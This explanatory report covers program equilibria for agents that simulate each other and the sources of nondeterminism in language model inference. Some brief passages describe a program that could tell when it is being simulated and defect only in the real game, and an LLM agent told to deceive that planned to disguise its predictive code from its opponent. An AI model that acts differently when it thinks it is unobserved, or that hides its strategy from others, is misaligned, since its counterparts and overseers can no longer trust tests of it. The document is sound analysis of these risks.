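A seller can test offers on a copy of a purchasing agent because the agent is not trying to predict the seller at the same time. If each side can read or run the other, each prediction depends on the other. Game theorists study this case by having players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing an action.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

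Suppose two players face a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each can take 1 for themselves (defect) or give 3 to the other (cooperate). If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that cooperation is possible if both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The comparison always finishes because each program reads the other's text without running it.

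The same method can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, including lopsided outcomes. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, they average 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because switching to a different program would earn it at most 1.

The equilibrium is brittle because it depends on the exact text. An extra space would be enough to break it, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2026). So would writing the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", although the logic is the same. Looser comparisons can be exploited. As Oesterheld remembered it, many programs in an early tournament searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected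 anyway.

For language model agents, the players also have to decide what counts as the program. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest including the architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings such as temperature. Suppose two operators compare files describing their agents and, if the files match, let the models choose the action. If the files leave out the temperature, one operator can run its model at a setting that makes defection more likely. If they include the temperature but not the seed, a match shows that both agents have the same odds of defecting, but an operator can still search for a seed that makes its agent defect.

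Including the seed prevents this search, but the operators then have to agree on a seed. Two operators who each picked a 32-bit seed at random would match about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Identical agents with the same seed and input also make the same choice, which is a problem when, for example, two delivery agents need different time slots. Tennenholtz's general program avoids this problem by reading which player it is acting for.

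### Why two deterministic simulators never finish

Operators who write their agents separately need programs that respond to the other program's behaviour rather than its text. The obvious approach is for program A to simulate how program B would act against it, then copy that action. This works if only one program simulates the other. If both do, A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and so on.

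Two deterministic programs cannot escape this loop. Each time A runs, it has the same code and input as before, so it runs B again. A counter could end the chain after ten levels, but each program could also use it to detect whether it was in a simulation. An opponent could then submit a program that cooperates at every simulated level and defects in the real game.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) uses randomness to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. If both players submit this program, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies that action, so both players cooperate.

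The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations. When ε is 5%, that is 19 simulations, or 20 runs including the real one. About one chain in 22 takes more than 60 runs. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain.

Cooperation is also an equilibrium here. Suppose one player switches to a program that defects with probability q. Oesterheld's program at 5% copies a simulated defection 95% of the time, so it defects with probability 0.95q. The player who switched expects

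q + 3(1 − 0.95q) = 3 − 1.85q

which is highest when q is zero. A program that always defects earns only 1.15. With these payoffs, the argument holds for any ε below two thirds.

Randomness makes prediction possible here, whereas private randomness made the robot in the trust game harder to predict. But a fixed seed can bring the loop back. If every simulated copy restarts its random number generator from the same seed, they all draw the same first number. With a 5% chance of not simulating, there is a 95% chance that this number makes every copy simulate, and the loop never ends. The copies can avoid this by continuing the sequence of random numbers instead of restarting it.

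The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Both have the weakness of cooperating even with opponents that always cooperate. Oesterheld told Filan that this is hard to fix, because a program would have to work out what its opponent would do if the program itself defected.

Some programs avoid the loop by searching for a proof instead of running the opponent. One version cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The proof is easy against Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that such pairs can cooperate in equilibrium. Proofs are much less practical when the opponent is a large neural network, but a program can still run the network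 without understanding how it works.

### Shared random numbers

With three players, Oesterheld's program may never finish. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so simulations multiply faster than they finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that the probability of finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that a program doesn't simulate the others. Here ε is 5%, so the limit is about 5.3%.

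Giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 solves this. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02 and ε is 5%, the count is three. The program then simulates every player, including itself, with one, two and three numbers removed from the front of the sequence. Those copies get counts of two, one and zero, and a copy with a count of zero acts immediately. All the branches of the simulation therefore stop at the same number.

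The result works like a repeated game played inside the programs. The copy with a count of zero plays the first round, and each later copy receives the moves from all earlier rounds before it acts. A copy has no information about whether further rounds follow, so it cannot determine whether it is the real agent. Cooper and colleagues proved that with shared randomness and a small enough ε, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's result, which relied on comparing the programs' text, and it does not require identical programs.

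The method needs to store simulation results and reuse them. With three players and a count of 19 (the average at 5%), simulating every branch separately would take about 275 billion runs, but only 57 of these are different, three for each earlier round. Reusing results works because each program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and random numbers. A language model agent would therefore need to accept a supplied seed and reproduce its output exactly.

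DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) also extended Oesterheld's idea to more players in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, using a shared source of randomness that stops all simulations at the same depth. Their agents can also disclose private information selectively. In one example, a country that lets inspectors confirm its military strength would also reveal its weak point to them. It could make this disclosure depend on what the other country's program commits to do.

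### What changes without a shared source

If each program has only private random numbers, it can pass them to the copies it simulates, but its simulations no longer match those of the other players. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

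Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each chain of simulations. Each of the other pirates sees her defect with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what she really does, so they both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. Her average payoff is about 11.19 when she defects and 9.44 when she cooperates, or 10.75 overall, so she benefits from defecting. If the others respond by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. With shared random numbers, the other two would see the same simulated history and could hire lawyers together.

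Cooper and colleagues proved that the pirates can't fully cooperate through programs that can only run each other, unless the programs share randomness or can punish a player by not finishing. However, private randomness is enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from each player's action, because punishments then add up even if they don't happen together. In another of their three-player games, defecting gains a player 5, but the other two players can each respond by reducing the defector's payoff by 3. If the player defects with probability q, the expected gain is at most 5q − 6q(1 − ε), which is negative when ε is below one sixth.

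Running an agent more than once can also help. Suppose an investor can keep $3 or send it to a partner, who receives double. The partner can keep all $6 or return $4. A partner who keeps everything with probability q, against an investor who simulates once and sends the money only if the simulated partner returns $4, expects

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q²

This exceeds 2 when q is small, so the partner gains by cheating occasionally. If the investor runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the partner expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is at most 2. The partner then gains nothing by cheating, even though the investor never learns the exact value of q. One simulation would be enough if the partner were deterministic.

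### What a public seed could contribute

Agents could take their shared random numbers from a public source, such as a beacon. They would have to agree on the source, the value of ε and how to turn the source's output into a sequence. Filan doubted that independent agents would manage this, since there are many public sources. Oesterheld replied that programs with slightly different values of ε would still finish, although their simulations would no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. If the agents used different sources, they would have no shared randomness.

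The operators must also commit to their programs before the seed is known. An operator who already knew the sequence could write a program that cooperates unless it receives the whole sequence. Every simulation would then cooperate, and the real agent would defect. An agent that could look up the beacon while running could do the same. A neutral party would therefore have to run the programs without internet access and supply the numbers to them. The seed could be public afterwards, so that everyone could check the result.

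Cooper and colleagues also let programs detect and punish the use of private random numbers. Filan pointed out that agents might not all agree to this rule. Oesterheld accepted that some private choices, such as that of a password, might deserve an exception.

### Simulating the whole encounter

Kovarik and colleagues replace the separate simulations with one device that simulates both agents together and shows them the result. A single simulation would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who had seen its result would know they were real and would defect.

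The device therefore gives the simulated agents the same device, and each time it has some chance, say 1%, of not running the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with a 99% chance of another round each time. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. However many simulations an agent has watched, it should believe it has only a 1% chance of being the real one. If both agents' strategy is to cooperate until they see the other defect, an agent that instead always defects earns an average of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 rather than 3.

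Like repetition, the device allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. An agent could demand that its opponent accept a loss whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect if it refuses. Nobody can simulate an agent this way unless its owner delegates the decision to it, so Kovarik and colleagues expect players to join only if they do better than they would without the device. The argument also requires that agents can't tell a simulation from reality.

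### Language models that read each other's code

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, language models wrote programs to play repeated games. The setting is close to Tennenholtz's because each program could read its opponent's current code while running. The researchers did not fix the decoding to make the agents predictable, and in the runs that compared populations of agents, Kimi-K2 wrote its programs at temperature 0.7. The paper's "seeds" are independent repeat runs. Sampling affected which program an agent submitted, but the program then played without the model, so its moves were random only if its code drew random numbers.

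In a separate test, pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that programs can cooperate without being exact copies. But the prompt recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs may have cooperated because of the history of play rather than the similarity of their code.

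In a contest to collect coins on a grid, one agent was told to use deception when it helped. It noticed that its opponent's program was fully deterministic, so it wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next square and chose its own move accordingly. It also planned to disguise this prediction as a simple rule, because the opponent would later read the code. Across the experiments, though, agents with this instruction did not substantially outscore their opponents.

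## Whether the same settings produce the same behaviour

In the coin-collecting contest, one agent could predict another's next square because ordinary code returns the same move whenever the position is the same. A seller who tests offers on a copy of a purchasing agent needs the same consistency from the agent. The first of the five premises behind using decoding as a commitment device is that fixed decoding makes the agent's action a function of its input.

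Fixed decoding removes chance from the last step, in which software turns logits into a token, but the logits can still vary. The server computes them anew for each token, and the results depend slightly on how busy it is, which chips it uses and what it has stored from earlier requests. These conditions are all part of x, which stands for everything that enters the computation. Sellers and operators who rent the model from a provider rarely know any of them.

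### Rounding and server load

Computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and any result between the two rounds to the closer one. Adding 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003 from left to right gives 1, because each step produces 1.003, which rounds back to 1. Adding them in pairs gives 1 and 0.006, and their sum of 1.006 rounds to 1.0078. GPUs, the chips that run most language models, usually carry extra digits within a sum, which makes such differences smaller but doesn't remove them. Thinking Machines, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

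The order changes because a server processes requests from many customers together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order depends on how the software divides the work among a GPU's many cores, which run at the same time. If the batch is small, the software keeps the cores busy by splitting each sum between several of them and then combining the parts, as in the addition by pairs. If the batch is large, each core has enough to do and can work through a whole sum from left to right. The reply to one customer can therefore depend on how many others are using the server.

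A language model server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again. Its replies look random to one customer because that customer can't see or control what the others send. Many people attribute the variation to the random timing of the GPU's cores, with whichever core finishes first adding its part first, but Thinking Machines showed that this is mostly wrong for language models. It repeated the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results each time.

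In September 2025, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the text names Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the variation therefore arose after that point.

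The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size. This property is called batch invariance. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to the text before it) all needed the change. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS reported similar results after adding such kernels to SGLang. In 50 trials of each test, SGLang's ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

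Sampling with a known seed also requires each request to receive the same random noise on every run. When one request finishes, the server may move another to a different place in the batch, and software that assigns random numbers by place would then give the moved request different noise. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues attach the random number generator to the request, and SGLang computes the noise from the seed with a hash function. Without such a measure, output from a fixed seed may be harder to reproduce on a shared server than output from greedy decoding, which uses no noise.

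### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from a small model on one GPU. The job took 26 seconds with vLLM's ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to about 34%, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

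The slowdown can be much greater for large models. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three of them and found that it reduced tokens per second by up to 74%. Their own method keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size by filling empty places with dummy tokens. It produced between 15% and 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode. It works best on a busy server, and was slower than the batch-invariant kernels when there was only one active request and more than 64 places to fill.

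A batch-invariant mode slows every request on the server, even if only one customer needs it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once and required one to be reproducible, which cut SGLang's speed from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their alternative generates tokens quickly in the ordinary way, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks and discards any that don't match, so the customer sees only tokens that passed the check. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction, and the mixed batch ran at 911 tokens per second.

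This selective method suits commitments because an operator could request repeatable arithmetic only for the messages a counterpart relies on. Even the general slowdown would matter little to most operators. If a run costs a cent and the price rises in line with computing time, SGLang's 34% slowdown adds about a third of a cent to a decision about a parts delivery. A provider that serves millions of customers has a stronger reason to leave the mode off.

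### Near ties and different hardware

Rounding rarely changes which token the model picks. In the earlier example, "accept" had a logit of 2.0 and "reject" had 1.5, so "accept" would stay ahead even if rounding changed the gap by 0.06. The inspection agent's choice was much closer, with "inspect" at 2.00 and "skip" at 1.96. The same change could put "skip" ahead, and an agent that decodes greedily would then skip an inspection that the supplier expected.

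Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a near tie of this kind in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first gap corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in a logit of that size can close such a gap.

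If one token differs between two runs, every token after it can differ too. Gond and colleagues ran each of 350 requests by itself and then again on a busy server. The two replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually differed again almost immediately.

Reasoning models are especially sensitive, since they write thousands of tokens before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across the setups, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three questions, and the length of its typical answer had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For the two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviations were below 2 points for accuracy and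 about 200 tokens or less for length.

The type of GPU matters to a seller who runs a copy of an agent, because the seller may not own the same chips as the operator. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on four sets of problems using three types of Nvidia GPU, with greedy decoding in bfloat16 and the same software on every machine. Between 31% and 100% of the problems in a set produced different text on at least one of the GPUs, with a median of about 85%. The chips differ in how they add numbers internally, and the software also chooses different kernels for each type.

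Cooper, Jeong and colleagues also measured how common near ties are. The leading token was less than 0.1 ahead of the runner-up at about 1% of positions, and less than 0.001 ahead at about one in 10,000. The share of positions with a lead below some small number δ is therefore roughly ρδ, with ρ around 0.1. If a change of GPU shifts the lead by δ, the token flips only if the lead is smaller than δ and the shift goes the wrong way. For a text of L tokens, this gives

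chance of at least one flip ≈ 1 − (1 − ½ρδ)^L

The median shift between GPUs was 0.063 in bfloat16. With 32-bit arithmetic it was 0.000018 between two of the GPU types. Putting these figures into the formula shows how much depends on the length of the text:

| Tokens up to and including the decision | 16-bit arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 0.002% |
| 500 | 79% | 0.05% |
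| 5,000 | over 99% | 0.4% |

These estimates are rough. The paper's fuller calculation typically gave about 1.5 times the measured rate. Still, an agent that decides in its first few tokens is far easier to reproduce than one that reasons for several pages first. Extra precision reduces flips in proportion but can't eliminate them, because some leads will always be smaller than the remaining error.

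With a known seed, the gap between the two options' totals of logit and noise determines whether a small numerical shift can change the agent's choice. In the inspection protocol, the totals were 2.20 and 2.86, so a shift of 0.06 would not have changed the result. About 3% of seeds would bring the totals within 0.063 of each other. Under greedy decoding, the gap between the same agent's logits is 0.04 every time. The operator and supplier could agree to draw a new seed whenever the totals are less than 0.2 apart. They would redraw about 10% of the time, and the probability of an inspection would stay at about 51%.

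Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits is the simplest remedy for differences between GPUs, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory use by storing most weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before use. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues made every GPU add numbers in the same order during the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. Their method ran between 1.2 and 3.1 times as fast as that of Yuan and colleagues. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, every text matched across the three GPUs. In the other, one token out of 381,426 differed because of an attention kernel they had not replaced, but the final answer was the same.

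Large models run on several GPUs, and the number of GPUs also affects the order of addition. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) remove this effect with kernels that always combine the partial sums in the same tree-shaped order. Most deterministic software comes with a narrower guarantee. Zhao and colleagues, for example, guarantee the same output only if the weights, settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same. A supplier can meet that condition by renting the same type of machine as the operator, and services that sell verified inference, such as EigenAI, can standardise the hardware.

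### Stored text and compressed weights

An agent resends its whole transcript to the model at every step. Many servers use prefix caching, which keeps the intermediate results so that the same text isn't processed again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether prefix caching changes what an agent writes. The researchers gave models 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use. They sent one request at a time and decoded greedily, so that other customers' requests and random sampling could not affect the results.

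With the cache off, repeated runs produced identical tokens for all ten combinations of model, software and number format. With the cache on, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model differed from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with four-bit weights. Reducing the number of bits per weight, called quantization, is a common way to fit a model onto a cheaper machine.

The cached and uncached calculations differ because the server groups the tokens differently. It processes the agent's own tokens one at a time as the agent writes them, and caches the results. If it has to process the transcript again, it handles many tokens together, which changes the arithmetic. Quantization made the difference between the two calculations larger, by a factor of 4.9 from 16-bit to three-bit weights, but hardly affected the number of near ties. When the researchers converted the four-bit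 weights back to 16 bits and ran them with 16-bit kernels, only 33.4% of tasks diverged, so the extra divergence came mainly from the arithmetic for compressed weights.

For the four-bit model, the researchers also recorded how far ahead the leading token was in the uncached run and whether it changed in the cached one:

| Lead over the runner-up | Tokens | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
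| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Only 65 of about 9,000 tokens (0.7%) flipped, but this changed 65 of the 80 tasks. The first difference usually came within the first four of about ten requests. It could then alter a tool call, and therefore everything the agent read afterwards.

An agent's text can change without changing its decision. The study counted a task as divergent if even one token differed, including in harmless wording. A second test, on 500 school mathematics problems, better shows how often the result changes. The four-bit model's text differed between the cached and uncached versions for 45.4% of the problems, but only 12 answers (2.4%) went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A negotiating agent's actions would probably change at a rate between these two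 figures, depending on how many of its choices are nearly tied.

Caching can make a copy of an agent respond differently from the real one, even in a careful test. Suppose a seller has exchanged five messages with a purchasing agent and wants to test a sixth on a copy. If the seller pastes in the whole transcript, the copy processes it all at once, while the real agent uses results that its server stored along the way. To match the real agent, the seller has to replay the negotiation one message at a time, starting from the same cache.

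Earlier conversations with other people can also change an agent's behaviour. By default, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, keeps a second cache of past conversations and reuses whichever is most similar to the new one. Repeated runs of the same tasks diverged in 31 of 80 cases with this cache on and in only one with it off. But when the researchers put the cache into a known state before each task, runs with caching repeated exactly, whatever the order of the tasks. The agent was therefore still deterministic, but its input included the state of the cache.

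An operator can switch caching off or reset it before each negotiation. Switching it off is expensive for an agent with long transcripts. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites an evaluation in which caching cut agents' costs by 41% to 80%, so running without it would cost 1.7 to 5 times as much. Resetting it costs less because the agent can still reuse cached text from the current negotiation.

### Clocks, tools and memory

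Even repeatable arithmetic gives a different answer if the agent's input has changed, and some changes are easy to miss. The prompt template for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, inserts the current date. When tests by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced texts that differed between GPUs but would otherwise have matched. The researchers could have mistaken this for a hardware problem, and they fixed the date for all the results they reported.

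A seller that tests an offer on Thursday and sends it on Friday faces the same difficulty. It can set the copy's clock to Friday if it knows the agent will see a date. A time given to the second is harder to match because the seller doesn't know exactly when the server will read the message.

Tool results are a larger problem because they can change for good reasons. If the purchasing agent looks up the price of steel before it answers, the seller can't compute the answer until it knows what price the agent will see. The operator could make the agent predictable by having it use Monday's price all week, but the agent would then overpay if steel became cheaper on Wednesday. Alternatively, the operator can let the agent use the current price and give the seller the rest of the input. The seller can then run the copy with several possible prices and learn, for example, that the agent accepts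 an offer of $16,000 only if steel costs more than a certain amount.

Tools can also fail. If a price service times out and the agent receives an error message, it may refuse an offer that it would have accepted a minute later. To avoid this, an operator can write a rule for missing data, such as using the last price that both sides have seen.

The agent's memory also has to stay the same. An agent that keeps notes on its dealings may add a line about another supplier's late delivery between the seller's test and the real offer. The operator can give the agent a fixed copy of its notes for the negotiation and update them afterwards.

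### Who controls the settings

Operators who rent a model can use only the settings that the provider accepts, and providers of leading models have been removing those that control the randomness of sampling. In 2026, Google announced that two of its models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash, disregard any value a customer sends for temperature, top-k or top-p. The change also applies to all later Gemini models, and future generations will return an error if a request includes any of the three. In its documentation, Google advises customers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

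Anthropic removed the same settings from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores them if a customer sends them. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. LiteLLM, another program that connects to many models, lists temperature and top-p as unsupported in Claude Fable 5 in its *Day 0 Support* documentation. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 has the same interface as Fable 5 apart from a few changes, none of which restores the settings.

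OpenAI has offered a seed setting in its API since 2023, but it promised only a best effort to return the same output. Users report that the company now treats the setting as deprecated.

The newer models also give operators less control over how the agent reaches a decision. Fable 5.1 chooses when and how long to reason before it answers. Operators can't turn this feature off, so many tokens may precede the one that states the decision. Operators could make the decision the model's first token by writing the opening words of its reply, but Anthropic and Google have both stopped allowing this. Operators also can't force Fable 5.1 to call a particular tool.

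A setting that a provider ignores is riskier for a commitment than one it rejects, because the operator sees no error. An operator might publish a sampling procedure that specifies temperature zero and send that value with every request, while the model still samples at whatever temperature the provider has chosen. The published procedure would be inaccurate even though the operator had followed it, and a seller who relied on it might expect one answer when several were possible.

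A seller can't run its own copy of these models, because the companies don't release the weights. It can send the agent's prompt to the same provider many times, but this shows only how likely the agent is to take each action. In the basic trust game, learning only these odds gave Alice no reason to pay for a check. In practice, knowing the odds is almost as good as knowing the action if one action is nearly certain, as it was for Foster's models at temperature 1. Google's advice to write explicit rules can help, since a clear rule can make one answer much more likely than the others.

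Providers can also change which model answers. Google made Gemini 3.6 Flash the default for its Antigravity agent, so an operator who had not chosen a model would get a different one without changing any setting. According to LiteLLM, when a request to Fable 5 triggers a safety check on cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. This should rarely affect an agent that buys machine parts, but one that buys laboratory chemicals might switch models mid-negotiation.

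An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid all these restrictions. It can decode greedily or fix a seed, turn on batch-invariant kernels, reset the cache, and keep the same weights and software for as long as it likes. It can also tell the supplier which type of GPU it uses and how many. If the operator rents an open model from a hosting company instead, the supplier can still get the same weights, but the host may choose the hardware, number format and batch size. The operator then needs the host to disclose these choices and keep them fixed until the supplier has finished checking.

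## What greedy decoding and fixed seeds cost in output quality

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can make an agent repeatable by decoding greedily or by sampling with a fixed seed. Both require repeatable arithmetic, which slows the server, but they affect output quality differently. Greedy decoding allows only one text for each input, and that text may be worse than a typical sample. Sampling with a fixed seed at normal temperature gives the same average quality as ordinary sampling, but the agent returns the same text, good or bad, whenever it gets the same input.

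### Repeating one draw

Suppose a purchasing agent that uses ordinary sampling misreads a certain offer 10% of the time. If it receives that offer 100 times and uses a new random seed each time, it will misread 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With a fixed seed, it misreads either all 100 or none. One seed in ten causes the misreading, so the average across seeds is still 10, but the standard deviation is 30.

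If the agent misreads the offer, the seller can't get a better answer by sending it again in the same words. In return, the operator can test the agent on that offer once and know for certain whether it will make the mistake.

Even a randomly chosen seed can make the agent lean towards rejecting every offer if the first token of each reply gets the same noise. An operator can avoid this by combining the seed with an order number, so that each order gets its own noise. Combining the seed with the text of the offer would be riskier, because a seller with a copy of the agent could reword the offer until the noise was favourable.

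### How greedy decoding gets stuck

Text that always follows the likeliest token tends to repeat itself. Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2019. It became less severe as models improved, then returned with models that reason at length, according to Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*

Researchers gave nine open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and classed a response as looping if any 30-gram, a passage of a sentence or two, appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the share of responses that looped ranged from 4% for QwQ-32B to 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Raising the temperature reduced looping in every model. Larger models in a family looped less, and most models looped more on harder problems.

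OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on QwQ-32B's answers, looped in 30% of its responses. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would have looped as rarely as QwQ-32B did, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that loops come largely from errors in what a model has learned. They trained small models on an artificial task to find out how such errors cause loops.

In this task, a start point leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a list of all the connections and writes out a walk. In the training examples, the walker picks a branch at random, follows it to the end and, if the goal isn't there, returns to the start and picks again. This takes five attempts on average, or 30 steps at six steps per attempt.

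A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 20%. The trained model gave some branches a few percentage points more than others, and it mostly favoured the same ones each time it returned to the junction. On consecutive visits, its first choice was the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable branch, so these small preferences kept sending the model back to one or two branches. It reached the goal in only 44.43% of tests, about the rate expected from trying just two branches, and visited its most frequent branch 11.84 times on average. At the positive temperatures tested, it reached the goal about 99% of the time and visited its most frequent branch only about 2.1 times. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 29.56 steps, almost exactly the average expected from choosing branches at random.

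A small change to the training examples removed the loops. Once the walker had tried a branch, the researchers lowered that branch's probability by 10 percentage points and divided those points among the untried branches. After one failed attempt, the used branch had a probability of 10% and each of the others 22.5%. A model trained on these walks never visited a branch twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Pipis and colleagues tested this remedy only on the artificial task, and an operator who uses somebody else's model usually can't retrain it this way.

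A harder version of the task produced loops for another reason. At each point, the training walks went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The model didn't learn which branch led to the goal, so it split the 0.7 across all five branches, giving each about 0.14. That made returning to the start, at 0.3, the most likely step, and greedy decoding kept choosing it. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20%. Sampling broke the loop but only raised accuracy to about the level of guessing, because the model still hadn't learned which branch was correct.

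Real models show a similar preference for safe steps. In one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues had it and the larger QwQ-32B continue from the point where the loop began, at a temperature of 0.7. QwQ-32B found a useful idea in 34 of 50 continuations, while OpenThinker3-1.5B did so in one. Loops are also hard to leave, because a model assigns a higher probability to a passage with each repetition.

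A purchasing agent that gets stuck repeating itself never reaches a decision. Under greedy decoding, it will get stuck on the same offer every time, and a seller with a copy of the agent could search for messages that cause this. A published rule therefore needs to limit the length of the reasoning and set a default action, such as refusing the offer, if the agent reaches the limit.

### When sampling improves accuracy

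Arthur (2026) notes in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* that developers of reasoning models usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics or reasoning. The warning doesn't apply equally to every task. In negotiation tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about the same at 0, 0.7 and 1.

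Three studies from 2026 compared accuracy with and without sampling, and their results point in different directions:

| Model | Task | Greedy | Sampled | Temperature when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2-bit weights | Mathematics | 60.6% | 65.0% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2-bit weights | Mathematics | 16.0% | 17.2% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Planning puzzles | 95.0% | 97.2% | 0.6 |
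| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 66.7% | 60.0% | 0.6 |
| Phi-4 | Turning formulas into word problems | 35.7% | 13.9% | 1 |

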